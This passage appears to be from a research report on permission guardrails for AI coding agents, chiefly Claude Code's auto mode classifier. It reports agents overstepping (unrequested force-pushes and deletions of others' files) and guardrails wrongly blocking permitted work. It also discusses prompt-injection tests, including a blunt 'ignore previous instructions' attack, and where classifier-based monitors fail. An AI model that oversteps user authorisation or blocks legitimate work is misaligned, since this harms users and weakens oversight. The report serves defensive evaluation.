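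The guardrail can then get more information by asking the user. In the branch example without ownership records, it could allow the deletion when the user named the branches, ask when the request was vague, and block the rest. If questions count as false positives, its false-positive rate would still be 40%, but it would block only 10% of the harmless deletions outright, and the user could approve the other 30% with one answer. It would also ask about 40% of the harmful deletions, where asking helps only if the user reads the list of branches before approving.

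## Claude Code's auto mode: a hybrid guardrail in wide use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs shell commands and uses outside services on a developer's behalf. It originally asked the user before almost every command and edit, and users approved 93% of these requests. People who have to approve requests repeatedly stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Some users turned the requests off. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a guardrail that combines rules and a learned classifier.

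Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026. In its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when the classifier lacked context about the user's systems. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August. By late November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to the product documentation page *Permission modes*.

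### The three tiers

The first tier is a set of rules. Tools that only read, such as file search, run without further checks, and so do commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode keeps narrow approvals, such as one for running the project's tests. It suspends broad ones, such as approval for every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. A company can also write deny rules, which block a command before the classifier reviews it.

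The second tier lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a classifier check. Anthropic exempted these edits because checking them would slow down routine coding, and because developers can review them through version control. In the current version, edits to certain protected files do go to the classifier.

The classifier is the third tier. It reviews almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

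On the log server, listing the old files would pass at the first tier because it changes nothing. The deletion would go to the classifier, which by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It would probably block the deletion if the user had only made a vague request to tidy up. This would be a mistake if the firm lets its engineers clear old logs. An administrator could prevent it by describing the exception in ordinary language in the classifier's settings.

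Auto mode is therefore a cascade, and the classifier never receives the actions that the first two tiers allow.

### How the classifier reaches a verdict

The classifier is an LLM judge, a general Claude model with a long prompt. In March the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by November the default was Claude Sonnet 5. The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to lean towards blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. The action runs if the model allows it; otherwise, the second stage gives the same model the same text, except that the final instruction asks it to reason before deciding.

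Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, which reduces wrong blocks but increases misses. The slower second stage runs only on actions the first stage flags, which saves money because most actions pass the first.

Some blocks in the prompt are unconditional, such as the one on sending a company's data to an outside destination. Others do not apply if the action falls under a listed exception or the user has specifically asked for it. In an example from Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Both kinds of block are instructions to a model, unlike the fixed rules in the first tier.

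The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming the user has already approved something. It also removes tool results, mainly to keep out instructions planted in them.

If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine without tool results whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since restored a little of the missing information. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and gives the classifier the result.

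A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent. An attacker would have to evade this scan, mislead the agent, and get the resulting action past a classifier that never receives the planted text.

### What follows a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A wrong block therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

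In March, Claude Code ended a session with no user present if the session reached either limit. According to the November documentation, the session now continues without running the blocked action. Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier returns no usable verdict. This default is cautious, but it means a technical fault can wrongly block an action.

### Anthropic's error rates

In March, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The second was 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

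| | Harmless calls wrongly blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage had flagged. It also cleared about 11% of the overstepping actions and 4% of the data leaks that the first stage had correctly flagged.

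The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, nine of which were missed, so the true rate for actions like these could be from about 9% to 30%. The estimate for data leaks is more precise, at roughly 4% to 7%, but real leaks may not resemble the synthetic ones.

The false-positive rate comes from a much larger set. If errors were independent, a session with 200 harmless calls would still have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996^200). The first stage alone would wrongly block about 17 of the 200 calls, and at that rate a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 calls. The second stage therefore makes auto mode usable for long tasks.

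If one reviewed call in a thousand were harmful and the classifier caught 83% of those, about 17% of auto mode's blocks would be correct, compared with about 1% using the first stage alone.

The 0.4% rate may not hold for other users, because the 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's employees, who may work differently. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the calls were file reads or project edits, which skip the classifier in normal use. If many were, the rate among calls the classifier normally reviews could be higher.

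### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as force-pushing a branch or deleting something, but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one.

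These errors differ from failing to recognise a dangerous command. A rule against force-pushes would have caught the first example, but also blocked every force-push a user had requested. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

According to the November documentation, to clear a block the user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough if the user doesn't also name the branch that would be overwritten. An approval normally covers only one action, unless the user states that it is a standing permission.

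The classifier also applies limits that a user sets in conversation, such as "don't push". It reads these limits from the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code drops the message that set it when condensing a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

A strict standard should reduce misses of this kind, but it will also frustrate users who think they have already given permission. Anthropic's later results don't include a new miss rate for real overstepping actions, so it is hard to tell how much the problem has shrunk.

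### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could change. Its 128 prompts covered four kinds of task: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. A typical prompt asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also held other people's similar jobs. For each prompt, a fixed answer key listed the targets the agent was allowed to change.

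Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 state-changing actions. Another Claude model labeled each one by comparing it with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 44. The table shows how auto mode handled the actions.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
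| 93 edits inside the project folder | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether the action was authorised.

Auto mode's results were more closely related to where the action took place. Half of the prompts concerned low-risk systems, such as a developer's test queue, and the other half concerned high-risk ones, such as live services. Auto mode caught 25% of unauthorised actions on high-risk systems, compared with 12% on low-risk ones, but it also blocked 35% of authorised actions on high-risk systems, compared with 9% on low-risk ones.

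The benefit to users was small. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks. The safe completion rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4% for service restarts but fell slightly for file deletion.

The overall miss rate of 81% also depends heavily on one kind of task. Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without them, auto mode would have missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or 64%.

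### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

The two figures come from very different actions. Someone at Anthropic had refused or later flagged each of the 52 real actions, so those cases may have been relatively clear. Ji and colleagues designed their prompts so that authorised and unauthorised targets looked almost the same. They attribute the gap to this difference in workload and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's result.

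The same explanation applies to wrong blocks. Most of the 10,000 calls by Anthropic's employees were probably routine, but many of the authorised actions in the stress test were risky operations on live services.

The remaining difference comes from the second tier. The test's simulated services kept their records in the project folder, so editing a file there could have the same effect as cancelling a job or deleting a stored object. Auto mode allowed all 51 unauthorised edits without consulting the classifier. Leaving these edits out lowers the miss rate from 81% to 70%, so they account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results. The choice of cases probably explains most of the rest.

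In an ordinary software project, the list of running jobs is on a server, so changing a local file would not cancel anything. The exemption for edits matters more when a company stores the configuration of live systems in its project files. Version control may help someone undo such an edit, but only after they notice it.

### What happened when users stated the limits

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer models. They also tested OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, which have similar automatic reviewers. They counted only actions that reached the reviewer, so the comparable figures from the earlier test are 70.3% and 31.9%.

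Claude Code's classifier allowed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). Codex's reviewer allowed 93% of unauthorised actions and blocked 10% of authorised ones, and Qwen Code's allowed 80% and blocked 31%. None of the three blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

The fall from 70% to 54% is weak evidence that auto mode has improved, because a difference this size could easily be due to chance. The verdicts are also unstable. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's classifier twice more, it allowed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

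Yang and colleagues then examined why the answer key forbade each unauthorised action. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 actions broke a restriction that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership, and the agent proposed deleting someone else's.

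The researchers added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete. They then resubmitted the same actions to each product's reviewer:

| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed: original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
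| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. This supports the sceptics' argument that much of the trouble comes from missing information about permission. It also means that many of the "misses" in the 81% figure were probably failures to enforce a limit nobody had stated, although the harm, such as a colleague's lost files, would be the same.

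The limits also helped the agents. When they repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

Real requests are unlikely to be this clear. Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. A user who wrote them by hand would forget some. An agent can ask about a vague request, but auto mode encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop for clarifying questions. This suits people who want to leave an agent running, but the classifier then has to resolve more of the ambiguity.

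A more capable model did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Opus refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Of 224 harmless actions from another test set, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

### Information that the classifier doesn't have

Once the limits were clear, the lack of tool results became a bigger obstacle. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. Yang and colleagues tested this with nine models under a common procedure. When the limits were stated, the models allowed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them.

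Without stated limits, tool results did not reduce misses overall. This fits Anthropic's finding in March that its classifier did no better with them. But if companies start writing down their limits, hiding the results will cause more misses. The reviewers' inputs contained no planted instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the reduction in misses from showing the results would outweigh the added risk from attackers.

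The command itself may also show too little about its effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a build command that deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file in the project. They built an alternative called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changed, and has a model decide whether to keep the result.

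Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code with auto mode on 682 development tasks in which carelessly carrying out the request could cause harm. The agent caused harm in 14.8% of them with the built-in classifier and in 10.0% when Caper replaced it. On 102 further tasks, where the harm was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, Caper reduced the rate of harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper also blocked 2.0% of the matching harmless tasks, compared with 3.9% for the built-in classifier.

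Both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. Wu and colleagues also wrote the 102 tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses. Still, both sides of the comparison used the same models, so the improvement probably came from observing the effects. Caper can't undo a message that has already left the computer, so Wu and colleagues turned off network access during the trial run.

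### People as the alternative

In March, Anthropic acknowledged that a 17% miss rate would be a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In August, the company argued in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that few people review actions that carefully. Anthropic built auto mode and ran or commissioned all the tests behind this argument.

By then, users were approving 97% of permission requests for single actions. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read the plans more closely.

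Many users had also reduced the number of permission requests they received, so for them the practical alternative to auto mode was little or no review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly as much. It is unclear whether the last two figures are percentages of all users or only of those with such rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

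The best evidence about human reviewers comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89.0%).

Fatigue appears to have contributed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

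Anthropic also reports how the two sets of verdicts overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, the testers would have caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. They refused 5% of those commands, compared with 15% of the ones that auto mode blocked. So the commands that auto mode missed also tended to be harder for people to catch, and adding a tired human reviewer would have reduced misses from 11.0% to 10.4%.

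The experiment is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but it probably overstates auto mode's advantage over a careful user working on their own code. The testers had no code of their own at stake. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's typical misses are actions the user may or may not have authorized, and a user knows better than any classifier what they meant to permit. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% could depend on which ones it chose. It also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode stopped harmless commands in the experiment.

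### Results from real sessions

Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

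This comparison involves real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both groups.

The number of blocks in real use is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't separate correct blocks from wrong ones. Gusto, a payroll company, reported that the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing down legitimate work. But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, as it did in March, and reviewed about 26 such calls per session, wrong blocks alone would affect 10% of sessions.

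### Hardening and planted instructions

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic used them to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. The classifier's input now includes whether a code repository is public, for example, and its rules about where sensitive data may go are clearer.

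Apollo then tested the new classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, including the shared ones, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on the unseen attacks suggests that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. But Anthropic didn't publish the effect on wrong blocks, so part of the gain could have come from blocking more actions of every kind. As Anthropic points out, the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

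Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. If repeated attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, this result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of such scenarios.

The test also can't show how much auto mode contributed, because the same models resisted nearly every attack without it. With all permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. The effect of a reviewer was easier to measure on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. OpenAI updated that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

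Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. Yang and colleagues' study provides a little. In 244 AgentDojo cases with planted instructions, Claude Code's agent never proposed an unauthorised action, so the classifier had no attacks to catch. It still blocked about 12% of the authorised actions in these tasks.

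## How many wrong blocks is one missed harm worth?

The second stage of auto mode's classifier removed most of the wrong blocks but let more overstepping through. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a wrong block, and designers disagree about this.

Some designers accept frequent interruptions to prevent rare harms that nobody can undo. Yang designed AgentTrust on the assumption that any change an agent makes may be permanent. If the judge is unreachable or part of the program crashes, AgentTrust holds the action for a person to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which studies when a guardrail should refer actions to a person, treats a missed dangerous action as catastrophic and a needless referral as an annoyance.

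Others argue that wrong blocks themselves lead to missed harms. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a safety architecture for agents, regards the false-positive rate as the most important measure in practice. If a guardrail keeps blocking legitimate work, people stop trusting it and switch it off, as many did with overly aggressive antivirus software.

### The probability at which blocking pays

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, C_miss the cost of allowing a harmful action, and C_block the cost of blocking a harmless one. If correct verdicts cost nothing, allowing the action has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

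p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block,

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If a missed harm is as bad as a wrong block, the guardrail should block any action that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad, it should block any action with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

The same rule picks a point on Ray's curve of the best achievable error rates. In terms of the likelihood ratio L(x) and the base rate π, the guardrail should block when

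L(x) > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_block / C_miss).

If one call in 1,000 is harmful and missing a harmful call is 999 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the likelihood-ratio cutoff is 1. The guardrail should then block any call that is more typical of harmful calls than of harmless ones.

The rule requires a score that matches the actual probability of harm where the guardrail runs. NEXUS asks for confirmation of a plan without rule violations when its score reaches 0.70, but its scores reflect a dataset of mostly unsafe plans. If 0.70 were the actual probability of harm, the threshold would imply that a missed harm is less than half as bad as a needless question. In a workplace where 2% of plans were harmful, the same score would correspond to a probability of about 1.2%, and the threshold would imply that a missed harm is about 85 times as bad as a needless question.

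### When to ask a person

Asking adds a third option. Suppose a question costs C_ask, and the person approves every harmless action but refuses only a share r of the harmful ones. The expected cost of asking is

C_ask + p × (1 − r) × C_miss,

so asking is better than allowing when p > C_ask / (r × C_miss).

The table shows the verdict with the lowest loss if a question counts as 1 unit, a wrong block as 10 and a missed harm as 1,000. These values are invented, but the 17% and 5% are roughly the shares of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused early in a session and after 50 or more requests, respectively.

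| Harmful actions the person refuses | Allow if p is below | Ask if p is between | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% | 0.11% and 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 17% | 0.59% | 0.59% and 1.07% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 0.99% | never | 0.99% |

With these weights, asking the reviewer is the best choice for a wide range of doubtful actions if the reviewer is attentive, but never if the reviewer is tired.

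*Oversight Has a Capacity* models a human reviewer's reliability as depending on how many referrals they have already received. Because the guardrail's threshold determines that number, the best threshold changes during a session. If the guardrail refers trivial actions early on, the reviewer judges later referrals less reliably.

### The break-even for a stricter guardrail

A developer usually has to choose between two guardrails with known error rates. Suppose the stricter one lowers the miss rate by Δm and raises the false-positive rate by Δf. Per action, it saves π × Δm × C_miss and costs an extra (1 − π) × Δf × C_block. It is worth using when

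C_miss / C_block > ((1 − π) / π) × (Δf / Δm).

In Yang's test with 300 scenarios, adding the judge to AgentTrust's rules cut the miss rate by 4.6 percentage points and raised the wrong-block rate by 6.7 points. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the judge is worth adding only if one missed harm is worse than about 1,455 wrong blocks (999 × 6.7 / 4.6). Over 10,000 actions, the judge would prevent about 0.5 harms on average and block about 670 more harmless actions.

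If each wrong block delays a user by one minute, 1,455 of them add up to about three working days. The judge would be worth adding if a typical missed harm were worse than losing that much time, such as the loss of a customer database, but not if it were a deleted file that someone could restore in an hour.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate and the test set:

| Harmful share of actions | Break-even, 300 scenarios | Break-even, 630 scenarios |
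|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 8.1% | 17 | 5 |
| 1% | 144 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 1,455 | 442 |

The figure of 1,455 is also imprecise because it is based on six extra catches and nine extra wrong blocks. Sampling error alone could put the true value anywhere from roughly 500 to 4,000. With the newer judge in Yang's June version, misses fell and wrong blocks did not rise, so the judge would be worth using however one weighs missed harms against wrong blocks, if its fees and delay didn't matter.

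The same formula applies to auto mode, whose second stage lowered the rate of wrong blocks by 8.1 percentage points but raised the rate of missed real overstepping by 10.4 points. If one reviewed call in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage is an improvement as long as one miss is less bad than about 780 wrong blocks. This estimate is rough because Anthropic had few real cases of overstepping.

### What the break-even leaves out

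**Users who switch the guardrail off.** Suppose everyone would keep AgentTrust's rules, which missed 5.4% of dangerous actions, but the judge's extra wrong blocks lead a share q of users to turn the hybrid off. The hybrid missed 0.8%, and users without a guardrail have no protection, so the overall miss rate is

0.8% + q × 99.2%.

If more than 4.6% of users (q) gave up on the stricter guardrail, it would let through more harm than the 5.4% that the rules alone let through. Friction therefore matters even to someone who cares only about preventing harm. How many users would give up depends on their patience, which a test on fixed scenarios can't measure.

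C_miss is an average, so a few very harmful cases can dominate it. Suppose five of the judge's six extra catches each prevented a harm worth 10 wrong blocks, and the sixth prevented one worth 100,000. The average would be about 16,700, far above the break-even, but without the sixth case it would be 10. A test with 129 dangerous actions is too small to measure how often such extreme cases occur.

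A wrong block can also be more harmful than a miss. *SentryBench* (2026), a test of agents for public-safety work, sets separate penalties in each scenario for missing a real emergency and for taking an unwarranted action. If a guardrail blocks a justified call for an ambulance, C_block may be larger than C_miss, which would raise the threshold for blocking above 50%. *SentryBench* includes a theorem that caution does more harm than good when attackers' leverage is limited enough.

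It also describes a check that can intervene only when untrusted text matches a pattern from a fixed list. Without a match, the check allows every call, so it can't cause a wrong block, but it also can't stop an attack that avoids the listed patterns.

The formula counts each action once, but an agent often tries again after a block. If each version of a harmful command had an independent chance of getting through, three attempts would raise the miss rate from 5.4% to 15.3% for AgentTrust's rules and from 0.8% to 2.4% for the hybrid. The break-even would fall from 1,455 to about 520.

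Retries also change the cost of a wrong block. If the agent recovers, the cost is a short delay. If it doesn't, the user loses the task. On average,

C_block = cost of the delay + (share of wrong blocks that end the task × cost of the lost task).

Two guardrails with the same false-positive rate can therefore impose very different costs.

### What counts as a wrong block

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened after two guardrails blocked calls during harmless conversations with an online retailer's agent. Tool-Guard uses fixed checks based on the shop's policy, the customer's records and earlier tool results, but doesn't read the conversation. Policy-Guard is an LLM judge that reads the policy and the conversation and works through a checklist for each tool. Both check only calls that change something, and give the agent a reason for each block.

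The researchers ran 1,242 harmless episodes with each guardrail, using agents based on six models. They compared every blocked call with the calls that the task authorised:

| | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with at least one block | 32 (2.6%) | 307 (24.7%) |
| Unauthorised calls blocked | 32 | 52 |
| Authorised calls held, then allowed | 0 | 175 |
| Authorised calls never allowed | 0 | 147 |

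All of Tool-Guard's blocks were correct because the agent had tried to use a forbidden tool or the wrong details, even though the customer's request was harmless. A tester who counted every intervention in a harmless episode as a false positive would still report rates of 2.6% and 24.7%.

Whether Policy-Guard's 175 temporary holds were wrong depends on when a call counts as authorised. Policy-Guard held these calls until the agent had completed a checklist step, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. If the policy requires that confirmation and the agent hadn't obtained it, the call was premature and the hold was correct. If the customer had already clearly agreed, the hold was a needless delay.

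The 147 calls that Policy-Guard never allowed were plainly wrong blocks. They occurred in 101 episodes (8.1%), and 100 of those failed. In one, the shop had already approved a refund without a return and recorded the approval in the customer's profile. The agent found the record, read back the details and got the customer's consent. Policy-Guard still blocked the refund three times because it required separate evidence that the shop had reviewed the claim, although the record was that evidence. The agent eventually passed the customer to a human colleague.

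If one lost task counts as much as 20 short delays, the 100 failed episodes make up about 92% of the weighted total of holds and failures. Fixing the blocks that never clear would then help much more than reducing holds.

In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, counting interventions alone would overstate the benefit of removing Policy-Guard's checklist. The number of interrupted harmless episodes fell from 32 to 10, but the number in which Policy-Guard never allowed an authorised call fell only from 17 to 9. All 10 episodes interrupted without the checklist failed.

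Agents completed 92.7% of the harmless tasks without a guardrail, 95.6% with Tool-Guard and 85.9% with Policy-Guard. Tool-Guard may therefore have helped some customers by blocking agents' mistakes. But its record is perfect partly because Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote its rules from the same policy that defined the correct answers, and checked in advance that the rules would not block any authorised call. The harmless tasks are also variations on only 23 originals, so a few difficult originals could account for many of Policy-Guard's failures.

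A false-positive rate can also be misleading if it includes turns in which nothing could be blocked. *Parallax* points out that an agent proposes no actions when it has no tools loaded, so the false-positive rate in those turns is zero. Including them lowers the average without reducing the number of wrong blocks users experience.

### Refusing or revising

In the log server example, a planted instruction might lead the agent to delete the backups as well as the old logs. Refusing the whole plan protects the backups but leaves the clean-up unfinished. The guardrail could instead tell the agent to leave the backups alone and continue the clean-up.

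*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* describes Tri-Guard, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to make this distinction. Before each tool call, Tri-Guard compares the proposed action with the user's request, writes a short analysis, and chooses one of three verdicts: proceed, update or refuse. "Update" sends the analysis to the agent, which proposes a new action for Tri-Guard to check. "Refuse" tells the agent to stop and explain why. If three updates don't produce an acceptable action, the run ends without the tool call.

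Tri-Guard learned from recorded sessions labelled by the type of task. The correct verdict was "update" when the agent had obeyed an injected instruction during a legitimate task, and "refuse" when the user's request was itself harmful. GPT-5.4 wrote the example analyses, and the developers discarded those whose verdict differed from the label.

They then tested Tri-Guard with four agents, and also put TS-Guard, the single-call classifier from *ToolSafe*, through the same cycle of feedback and revision. The table shows averages over the four agents. The injected tasks come from Agent Security Bench, and the harmful and harmless tasks come from AgentHarm.

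| Guardrail | Injected: attacks that succeeded | Injected: user's tasks completed | Harmful: harm score | Harmless: score | Harmless: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% | 47.8 | 86.5 | 1.6% |
| TS-Guard | 4.0% | 24.2% | 13.5 | 71.6 | 16.5% |
| Tri-Guard | 7.8% | 72.7% | 13.1 | 75.8 | 15.6% |

On injected tasks, Tri-Guard stopped most attacks and let users finish far more of their work than TS-Guard. On harmful tasks, the two did about equally well. Agents with Tri-Guard refused nearly as many harmless tasks as agents with TS-Guard, so being able to revise a plan did little to prevent refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On 51 ordinary tasks without attacks, agents with Tri-Guard completed almost as many as agents without a guardrail.

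The break-even approach also helps compare Tri-Guard with the same model before training. Training raised the success rate of attacks on injected tasks from 5.4% to 7.8%, but also raised task completion from 26.5% to 72.7%. Assuming every task contained an attack, the untrained model would be preferable only if one successful attack was worse than about 19 unfinished tasks.

These results may not extend to subtler attacks. The injected text in the main test was a blunt command to the agent to ignore its previous instructions, which makes it easier for a guardrail to identify the passage and tell the agent to disregard it.

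### When agents give up

In LeanGuard's tests, agents later completed more of the denied actions when the denial included a reason. AgentTrust goes further and suggests a replacement for some risky commands. For example, if a command would let everyone on a computer change a file, it suggests one that lets only the file's owner change it.

Agents can still abandon work they could have finished safely. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes guardrails that a coding agent's developers can derive from records of its past mistakes. Three reviewers examined 300 runs with these guardrails and found that 55 lost harmless work, mainly because the agent gave up after a guardrail intervened.

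Designers also have to decide what happens when retries run out. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested checks that block the call permanently and send a person the full history with all the feedback. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent's last proposal run after three rejections in the same turn, so that the experiment could continue, and counted any resulting violation as unsafe. Letting the call run would defeat the purpose of a deployed guardrail, but it had little effect on their results because only 28 of the 1,980 checked runs reached the limit. In those runs the objection was the same all three times, so more retries would probably not have helped.

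### How the cost of checking grows

Sah and colleagues measured the drawbacks of adding a planner and a verifier to agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. The same model planned each step, proposed the action and checked it against the policy. They used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

The table shows tokens per run without and with the additions. Only 5% of runs use more tokens than the 95th percentile.

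| Agent and task | Average run | Increase | 95th percentile | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 32,500 → 90,100 | 2.8× | 53,000 → 169,000 | 3.2× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 32,100 → 83,300 | 2.6× | 44,000 → 136,000 | 3.1× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 58,300 → 128,700 | 2.2× | 129,000 → 335,000 | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 52,900 → 107,700 | 2.0× | 107,000 → 298,000 | 2.8× |

Costs rise faster than the length of a conversation because the model rereads the earlier text at every call. If each turn adds t tokens and the model reads everything once per turn, n turns require

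t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. Doubling the length of a long conversation therefore roughly quadruples the cost. A verifier adds more readings and also adds its own messages to the text. Each rejection adds still more, which helps explain why the increase was larger in the most expensive runs.

This is only indirect evidence about the effect of session length, because Sah and colleagues did not plot cost against the number of turns. They capped runs at 15 or 30 turns, so the results don't cover day-long sessions. The planner also accounts for part of the increase.

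Other designs add much less overhead. *AgentGuard* raised the average cost of a run by 2.5%. Yu and colleagues' rebuilt judge checks only tool calls that would change something. It made about 1.4 model calls per airline conversation, compared with the roughly 12 or 13 that the planner and verifier added in Sah and colleagues' airline tests.

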